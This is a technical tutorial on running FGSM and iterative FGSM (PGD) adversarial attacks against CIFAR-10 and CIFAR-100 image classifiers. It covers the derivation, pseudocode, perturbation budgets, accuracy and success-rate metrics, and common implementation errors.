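# FGSM and Iterative FGSM Attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 Classifiers: How to Run Them and How to Read the Results

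## What these attacks do and what they are tested on

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and its iterative version alter an image so that a neural network misclassifies it. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the network's error. Iterative FGSM takes many smaller steps of the same kind. Researchers use both to measure how well image classifiers withstand deliberate interference, often on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs.

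### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The loss is a single number for how badly that output fits the true label. Most of the work on these attacks uses the cross-entropy loss, which, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, point out, equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

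L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the image, y its true label and θ the network's weights, the parameters learned in training. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves each weight in the direction opposite to the sign of its number.

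An attack uses the same algorithm but continues the calculation back to the input. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient has one number for each pixel value. A positive number means that slightly raising the pixel value increases the loss, and a negative number means that slightly lowering it does. The attacker changes the pixel values in the direction that increases the loss, and FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient to do this. The gradient describes the loss very close to the image and may be wrong a few brightness levels away, so many small steps, each with a fresh gradient, are usually more effective than one large step.

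### Adversarial examples and the budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that is within a small distance ε of a natural one and that the classifier gets wrong. This definition rests on the assumption that such a small change does not alter the true class. Papers differ on whether the classifier must have classified the original image correctly. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their attacks produce an "adversarial image", whether or not it fools the network.

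The distance throughout is the L∞ norm, the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. A pixel value is the intensity of one colour (red, green or blue) at one position, stored in the image file as a whole number from 0 to 255. The limit on the distance is ε, also called the budget. With ε = 8, the usual choice for CIFAR images, a value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108, and a value of 3 between 0 and 11, since pixel values can't be negative. All the values may change by the full ε at once, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Most software rescales pixel values to the range 0 to 1, where the same budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

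Such a limit is a poor model of a real attacker, who may rotate an image or cover part of it. Carlini and colleagues concede this but argue that a network that fails within a small L∞ budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They add that withstanding attacks within the budget does not imply that a network will withstand realistic ones.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Each dataset contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. An image has three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 input values in total, and an attack can change all of them.

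CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, neither the automobile class nor the truck class includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The trees superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

The finer division makes CIFAR-100 harder to classify, because a classifier has 500 training images per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and must separate classes that look alike. It also affects what an attack has to achieve. FGSM is usually untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class. Kurakin and colleagues considered untargeted attacks adequate for CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and very distinct. They found them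 less interesting on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, where an attack might only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. CIFAR-100 lies between the two, since an untargeted attack on an image of an oak succeeds whether the classifier labels it a maple or a tractor.

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. A network under attack can score below these rates, even zero, because the attack pushes each image away from its true class. Overall accuracy on either test set changes in steps of 0.01 percentage points, but accuracy on a single CIFAR-100 class changes in steps of a full point because each class has only 100 test images.

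Both datasets are still in regular use. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) tests pre-trained networks on both, among other image sets, using FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is the name most papers now give to iterative FGSM, usually started from a random point inside the budget. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small robust networks, reports results on both datasets for FGSM and 20-step PGD at ε = 8.

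### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack. Both have the whole test set as denominator, as in the formula that Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, use for N test images:

accuracy under attack = (images classified correctly after the attack) / N

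Their attack success rate, for untargeted attacks, has a smaller denominator. It covers only the M images that the network classified correctly before the attack:

attack success rate = (images right before the attack and wrong after it) / M

A CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy and 30% accuracy under attack classifies 9,500 test images correctly before the attack and 3,000 after it. If the attack corrects none of the 500 original errors, it has made the network misclassify 6,500 of the 9,500 images, a success rate of 68%. The two accuracy figures alone don't determine the success rate, because the attack may also correct some of the original errors. If it corrects 100 of them, it has caused 6,600 misclassifications, and the success rate is 69%.

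Some papers count differently. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, defines the success rate as the share of all adversarial images that the attacked network misclassifies. If the attacker alters all 10,000 test images, the same network's rate is 70% by this definition, because the 500 original errors now count as successes. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) counts only images that the network originally classified correctly, to separate the failures an attack causes from existing errors.

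The choice matters more when clean accuracy is low, as it usually is on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on PGD-attacked images from each dataset and then attacked it with 20-step PGD. The table lists their accuracy figures and the two success rates calculated from them, again assuming that the attack corrects none of the model's errors.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success over images first classified correctly | Success over all images |
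|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 30% | 68% | 70% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 51.5% | 38% | 48% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.5% | 28.5% | 50% | 71% |

The attack lowers the two ResNets' accuracy by similar amounts, 31 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100. But the first drop is 38% of the model's clean accuracy, and the second is 50%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless both its denominator and the clean accuracy are reported.

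Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is usually intractable for networks of ordinary size. When an attack fails on an image, a perturbation that causes an error may still exist. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound.

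### White-box and black-box attacks

An attack is white-box if the attacker computes it with the gradients of the network under test, and black-box if the attacker has no access to those gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the categories more broadly. Its white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and architecture, its black-box attacker has little or none, and "gray-box" attackers fall in between. For FGSM, the gradient is the deciding factor because the method cannot run without one. Assuming white-box access is generous to the attacker, but NIST explains that it tests a system against the worst case.

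An attacker without access to the target's gradients has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered images on another network, the source, and feeds them to the target, hoping they fool both. The attacker doesn't need to query the target while preparing the images, though it helps to train the source on similar data. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many altered images and uses its outputs to guide the attack. Score-based query attacks use the probabilities the target returns, often to estimate the gradient, while decision-based ones use only the predicted class.

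The same altered image can be used in both white-box and black-box tests. Mamede and colleagues attacked 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces and ran the images made against each detector through all 60. Of the 3,600 combinations, 60 were white-box tests, in which the images were run on the detector they were made against, and the other 3,540 were black-box. A report on a transfer attack therefore needs to name both the network used to make the images and the network they were tested on.

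### Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

Three kinds of classifier recur in the experiments. An ordinary classifier has seen only clean images in training. An FGSM-trained classifier has learned from images that FGSM altered, and a PGD-trained one from images that PGD altered. The last two are forms of adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put as a single optimisation problem:

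min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner part is the attacker's problem: finding the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss on one image as large as possible. E is the average over images and labels. The outer part is the problem of finding the weights that make this average worst loss as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two. Each step perturbs a batch of images by attacking the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

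If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a sufficiently low loss would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on those images. No practical attack finds the exact maximum. FGSM approximates it in one step and PGD in several, so the two kinds of training prepare a network for attacks of different strength. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 at ε = 8. Their wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. NIST still listed this among the method's limitations in 2025, but counted the method among the three most resilient classes of defence.

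### Origin of the methods

Researchers fooled spam filters with small deliberate changes as early as 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the work on attacking image networks in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which coined the term "adversarial examples". They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, to search for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. The search had to be run separately for each image. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network classified 51% of them correctly.

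The changes also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits in half and trained a network on each half. They then took images altered to fool the first network and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with FGSM, which needs only one gradient per image. They argued that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes, each in the right direction, add up to a large change in the output. On CIFAR-10, their attack raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%. They used a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the result is not directly comparable with later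 ones at 8/255. They also introduced FGSM training, which uses an equal mix of clean and attacked images. FGSM is fast enough to generate the attacked images throughout training.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the iterative version in 2016 as the "basic iterative method". They tested it on ImageNet, where it fooled the network more often than FGSM at budgets below 48. They also printed attacked images, photographed them with a phone and found that the network still misclassified many of the photos. A year later, Mądry and colleagues added the random starting point and brought the method to CIFAR-10 as PGD.

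## Computing a one-step FGSM attack

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the pixel values, then moves each pixel value as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss.

### Deriving the formula

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

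The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The L∞ norm limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel value gives the FGSM image:

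x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss:

ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

Many papers write J for the loss in the same formula. The size of a nonzero gradient entry does not affect how far its pixel value moves, so an entry of 0.0001 produces the same change as an entry of 0.1. A pixel value stays the same only if its gradient entry is exactly zero.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because its budget limits the L∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel value. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for how the best perturbation depends on the norm. If the budget instead limits the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, the best perturbation is parallel to the gradient, so pixel values with larger gradient entries change more.

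### Why many tiny changes add up

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that every gradient entry has an absolute value of 0.01 and that ε = 8/255. Changing one pixel value by ε then raises the linearised loss by only 0.0003. FGSM makes all 3,072 changes in the harmful direction, so the total rise is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the network gave the true class a probability of 0.9 before the attack, a rise of 0.96 in the cross-entropy loss lowers that probability to about 0.34, low enough for another class to have a higher one.

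Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. The changes are just as large, but about half of them lower the loss, and they mostly cancel. The average effect is zero and the typical effect, measured by the standard deviation, is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

This is about 55 times less than the FGSM rise, and it is as likely to help the network as to harm it. A rise of that size would lower the probability of 0.9 only to about 0.88. The ratio is the square root of 3,072, the largest possible for an image of this size. Real gradients are uneven, which lowers the ratio. If half the entries were zero and the others equal, it would be about 39.

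Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on FGSM images with training on images that had a random change of ±ε at every pixel. Their ordinary handwritten-digit network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at a budget of ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. Training with random changes lowered this error rate only to 86.2%, while FGSM training lowered it to 17.9%.

They also predicted that an attack's effect would grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to the square root of that number, because networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights. In the example above, doubling the image's height and width gives four times as many pixel values. If each gradient entry halves, the FGSM rise doubles to 1.93 and the typical random effect stays at 0.017. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images up to 256×256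 by copying pixels and trained a network at each size. Clean accuracy did not change with size, but the summed absolute gradient grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and the networks became easier to attack. Sufficiently strong PGD training removed this dependence on the number of inputs.

### When the approximation is exact

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the budget. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, weights w and a constant b, the loss is

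log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

This loss is curved, but it depends on the image only through the linear score w·x + b, and it always rises as y times the score falls. The perturbation that lowers y times the score the most therefore also raises the loss the most. It lowers y times the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used such a model to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

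With three or more classes, this guarantee does not hold even for a linear classifier, because the attacker must lower the true class's score relative to several others, and usually no single pattern of signs is best against all of them.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image moves. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. They measure how close the gradient is to constant by averaging the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. When they trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the cosine started at 0.85 and later reached 0.95. Up to that point, the average loss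 under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then, within one epoch, the cosine dropped to 0.05, and FGSM no longer found the damaging perturbations.

Other experiments also show that the quality of the approximation varies:

- Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to an adversarial version of it. The network's raw score for the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports the linear explanation along that line, but not in every direction.
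- Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and found that the average size of the gradient almost determined how often PGD fooled them. Their budget was about 1.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, a sixth of the usual one, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.
- Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared a one-step attack with an iterative one on ImageNet at a budget of about 16. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, one step reached on average 19% of the loss that the iterative attack found. On a version trained against one-step attacks it reached 7%.

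A one-step attack can fool a network without coming close to the highest loss, because the network misclassifies an image whenever any wrong class scores higher than the true one. Tramèr and colleagues' one-step attack made the ordinary Inception v3 misclassify 69.6% of the test images.

### The procedure

The pseudocode below attacks a test set of N images and measures accuracy before and after. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the perturbation budget eps is usually 8/255.

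```
put the network in evaluation mode and freeze its weights
clean = 0
attacked = 0

for each batch of images x with true labels y:
    track gradients for x
    scores = network(normalise(x))            # first forward pass
    clean += number of images where argmax(scores) = y
    loss = sum of cross_entropy(scores, y)
    g = gradient of loss with respect to x    # backward pass
    x_adv = clip(x + eps * sign(g), 0, 1)
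    scores = network(normalise(x_adv))        # second forward pass
    attacked += number of images where argmax(scores) = y

clean accuracy = clean / N
accuracy under attack = attacked / N
```

Evaluation mode matters because dropout and batch normalisation layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each image using the other images in its batch, so the gradient would come from a slightly different network from the one under test. Evaluation mode also keeps the images in a batch independent, so one backward pass gives the correct gradient for each of them. Summing the loss over the batch gives the same attack as averaging it, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, which doesn't change when the gradient is divided by a positive number.

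Most networks take inputs normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The pseudocode normalises inside the call to the network, so eps and the clipping limits stay in pixel units. The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) also keeps them in pixel units, but it computes the gradient on normalised images, undoes the normalisation, adds the perturbation, clips and normalises again.

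Clipping keeps the result a valid image, with pixel values from 0 to 255. At ε = 8, a pixel value of 250 can rise by only 5, and a pixel value of 0 with a negative gradient can't move at all. The clipped image is still the best one for the linearised loss, because each pixel value moves as far in the direction that increases the loss as ε and the pixel range allow. Without clipping, the attack could use pixel values outside this range, which would overstate its success.

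In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) warn that high accuracy on adversarial examples may indicate a robust network or merely a weak implementation of the attack. Clipping is optional in CleverHans, so users need to check the setting. The FGSM formula printed in the report also lacks the sign function. At ε = 8, code that followed it literally would change a pixel value with a gradient entry of 0.01 by 0.08 brightness levels instead of 8.

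Implementations also differ in how they treat images that the network misclassifies before the attack. Inkawhich's code skips them and counts them as errors, while the pseudocode above attacks every image. If the perturbation corrects some of the original errors, the pseudocode gives a slightly higher accuracy under attack.

Making the FGSM images takes one forward and one backward pass per image, and measuring accuracy on them takes another forward pass. For the 10,000 CIFAR test images, that is 20,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. A 20-step iterative attack needs 210,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes. The FGSM gradient doesn't depend on ε, so a tester can compute it once and reuse it for several values of ε, adding only one forward pass per image for each value. Setting ε to zero is a useful check because it must reproduce the clean accuracy exactly.

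### Which label to use

The standard formula uses the true label. An attacker with unlabelled images can instead use the label that the network predicts for the clean image. The two versions produce identical perturbations when the network classifies the clean image correctly, so on a CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy, they differ on only 500 of the 10,000 test images. On those 500, using the true label pushes the image further from the correct class, while using the predicted label pushes it away from a wrong class and may correct the error.

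For an ordinary classifier, the true label is the natural choice. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends the predicted label instead, to avoid label leaking, in which a network trained on one-step attacks learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. Using the predicted label keeps the perturbation from revealing the true label on images the network already misclassifies, but it doesn't make the attack any stronger on the rest.

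Both versions are untargeted. A targeted attack chooses a wrong class t and lowers the loss for that class, which reverses the sign of the step:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

With only two classes, targeted FGSM is the same attack as untargeted FGSM, since raising the probability of one class lowers that of the other. With 10 or 100 classes, the two attacks usually differ. A common target is the least likely class, which is the class the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image. This class usually looks very different from the true class, so it is a more useful target on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

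The least-likely-class step also works as an untargeted attack if any wrong prediction counts as a success. In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it lowered the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 slightly more than FGSM did. Accuracy was 27% to 31% at budgets from 2 to 16, compared with 31% to 37% under FGSM at budgets from 2 to 32. Because the step doesn't use the true label, it also avoids label leaking.

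Carlini and Wagner describe three other ways to choose targets. The tester can draw a wrong class at random, or attack every wrong class and report either the easiest or the hardest. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for trying every target. Trying them all takes 9 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, so the tester loses most of FGSM's speed on CIFAR-100.

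### Adding a random first step

If the loss is sharply curved right around the image, the gradient there may point in a poor direction. Tramèr and colleagues proposed R+FGSM, which first moves every pixel value by a small amount r in a random direction and only then computes the gradient:

x′ = x + r · (random signs)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − r) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

The two moves together change each pixel value by at most ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. If the loss is perfectly linear, the random move weakens the attack. With ε = 8 and r = 4, about half the pixel values end up 8 levels away in the direction that raises the loss and the other half return to where they started, so the expected rise in the worked example falls from 0.96 to 0.48.

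On real networks, the better gradient can more than make up for this. Tramèr and colleagues tested the random step on ImageNet with r set to half the budget, using the least-likely-class version of the attack. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
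| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step attacks | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on one-step attacks | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The random step helped against all five networks, most of all against the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks. Against that network it even beat a second gradient step, which means that the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. Two gradient steps did better against the other four networks, so they are normally the better choice when the tester has the compute for a second gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the random step makes transfer attacks less effective, because the resulting images are less likely to fool other networks.

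A later variant draws the starting point uniformly from the whole budget, takes a step of 1.25ε and clips the result back to the budget. It gives up less of the perturbation than the earlier variant, keeping about 86% of FGSM's expected increase in a linear loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied it as a training method and concluded that the random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate, and not through the randomness itself. The average perturbation is equivalent to about 7 per pixel value instead of 8.

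### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

The attack computes with decimal numbers, but ordinary image files store only whole ones. This doesn't affect FGSM with a whole-number budget, because CIFAR pixel values are whole numbers and adding or subtracting 8, for example, gives another whole number. The only risk is in the conversion, where computer arithmetic may turn 108 into 107.99999 and software that drops the decimals then stores 107. Rounding to the nearest whole number avoids this error.

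Other settings do produce fractional brightness levels, as do uniform random starts. A budget of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale is 7.65 levels, which rounds to 8 and takes the image slightly over budget. Rounding to the nearest whole number also erases any FGSM perturbation smaller than half a level.

Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, but matters for attacks that make much smaller changes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that some iterative attacks stop just past the border between two classes, so rounding can move the image back across it. Carlini and Wagner repaired such images by adjusting one pixel value at a time. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. To claim that saved images fool a network, a tester should save them in a lossless format such as PNG, reload them and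 measure the accuracy again.

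## Choosing the perturbation budget

The budget ε should be small enough that a person can still recognize an image's true label after any allowed change. If an attack changes a picture of a cat so much that people see a dog, a network that labels it a dog has made no mistake. No formula gives the ε at which this starts to happen, so the usual values come partly from judgement and partly from habit.

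### Reasons for a particular size

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one brightness level, because an 8-bit image file discards them. This argument only supports budgets below 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. They justified a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, about 64 levels, for handwritten digits by noting that each pixel is in effect either ink or blank paper and that people can still read the altered digits easily. Photographs carry much of their information in intermediate values, so the argument for digits does not extend to CIFAR images.

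Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets up to 128 on ImageNet, then kept to 16 or less for their remaining experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Mądry and colleagues say the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity. They regard the L∞ limit as one natural choice and leave more comprehensive measures to later research.

### The 8/255 convention

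Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 in 2017 without explaining the number. They published their code and invited other researchers to attack the network, and the budget has since become standard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, ranks CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Researchers have carried the same value over to CIFAR-100. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses one list of attack settings for both datasets.

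The main reason to keep 8/255 is that new results stay comparable with old ones. It also separates networks well. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack at this budget on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images, and measured accuracies from 0% to 67.8%. A much smaller budget would bunch the better networks near their clean accuracy, and a much larger one would push most of them towards zero.

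The argument against a budget of 8/255 is that some changes of this size alter what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four raters named its original class, or if one of the humans did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network.

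Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at about 90%, assuming people would correctly classify every altered image that the network got right. If this estimate is correct, 100% is not a sensible target at 8/255. Removing the invalid images would raise the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Ratings from three members of one research team can't establish the exact figure. But their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the attack caused much of the difficulty. The result also comes from an unusually robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Invalid images therefore matter little when a tester compares networks at 30% and 45%, but they matter a good deal when the networks are at 72% and 74%.

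The study covers only CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a change that leaves a tree recognizable as a tree might still hide whether it is a maple or an oak, so it is worth looking at a sample of the attacked images before assuming that 8/255 preserves the label. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to justify any norm limit they use. Using the same limit as other papers justifies comparing results with theirs, but it does not support a claim about what people can see.

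### Why a budget of 0.5 is too large

On the 0 to 1 scale, every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the range, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give that grey image a single label, which is correct for only one class. At this budget, no classifier can exceed 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100.

Mądry and colleagues raised this point against *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015), which they cite as reporting 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The figure came from an FGSM test, which tries only one image within the budget, and that image is not the grey one. The 70% score shows that FGSM missed damaging images within that budget.

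The argument assumes that 0.7 is on the 0 to 1 scale. Shaham and colleagues plotted FGSM accuracy for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues don't say which result they mean. The CIFAR-10 images were preprocessed. If that stretched the range of pixel values, 0.7 could be much less than half the range, and the grey image might lie outside the budget.

Smaller budgets allow part of the same effect. A budget of ε is enough to lower an image's contrast by a fraction 2ε, by moving each pixel value towards mid-grey in proportion to its distance from mid-grey. A budget of 0.25 can therefore halve the contrast of any image, while 8/255 can lower it by only about 6%.

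### Converting between units

The same budget has a different numerical value on each pixel scale. The table gives the number that corresponds to eight brightness levels.

| Scale on which the code applies ε | Value of ε |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 8/255 = 0.0314 |
| −1 to 1 | 16/255 = 0.0627 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.247 | 0.127 |

The last row is where mistakes are easiest to make. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of a colour channel is about 0.247. If the code adds 0.0314 to values that it has already normalised, the real change on the 0 to 1 scale is

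0.0314 × 0.247 ≈ 0.0077, or about 2/255

The attack then has a quarter of its stated budget, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The size of the error depends on the standard deviation used as the divisor. If it were 0.2, the real budget would be about 1.6/255.

Clipping on the wrong scale causes the opposite error. If the code clips normalised values to between 0 and 1, and the channel has a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, every original value below 0.49 becomes 0.49 and every value above about 0.74 becomes 0.74. This removes most of the image's contrast, so accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to the attack.

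To catch both errors, the tester converts each clean image and its attacked version back to the 0 to 255 scale and finds the largest absolute difference between them. For FGSM at ε = 8, this should be 8 for almost every image. A maximum of 2 suggests the normalisation error, and a maximum far above 8 suggests wrong clipping or a wrong scale. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem for their convolutional networks by leaving out normalisation, so the networks take values from 0 to 1.

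Budgets in different norms need a conversion too. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image change by 8/255, the L2 length is

0.0314 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

and the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.0314 × 3,072 ≈ 96. These are the largest values that the L∞ budget allows, and FGSM comes close to them unless clipping stops many of the changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets for attacks limited in those norms, as Scionis and colleagues list them, are much smaller: 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

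But an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by half its range, which an L∞ budget of 8/255 does not allow. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, and accuracy under attacks in one norm doesn't reliably predict accuracy under attacks in another. One network in the same comparison, trained against L2 attacks, kept 70.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 but only 29.6% at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

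### Reading budgets in older papers

Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper uses three budgets, each on a different scale. It uses 0.25 for handwritten digits. Its well-known ImageNet example uses 0.007, which equals one brightness level after the GoogLeNet network converts its input. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports an 87.15% error rate with a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed images.

A reader who took that 0.1 to be on the 0 to 1 scale would put the budget at 25.5 levels, three times today's convention. If the preprocessing only rescaled the pixel values, from a standard deviation of 0.247 to one of about 0.5, the budget was

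0.1 × 0.247 / 0.5 ≈ 0.049, or about 12.6 levels

Even this estimate is rough, because some preprocessing, such as whitening, mixes the values of different pixels to remove correlations between them. No single factor then converts a limit on the processed values into a limit on the original pixel values. The result still shows that FGSM can make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fail on most images, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. To compare its robustness with a later network's, a tester would have to run FGSM on both at the same budget in pixel units.

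### Sweeping the budget

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, since results at a few values may not fully reflect a network's behaviour. A practical set of values for FGSM is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM can use the same gradients at every ε, but an iterative attack has to start again at each one and may need a different number of steps.

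The curve of accuracy against ε begins at the clean accuracy. A steep early fall means that small perturbations change the prediction for many images. Robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Accuracy measured under FGSM can rise, however, because FGSM always takes the full step. It may land in a small region of wrong predictions at ε = 4 but pass beyond it to a correct prediction at ε = 16.

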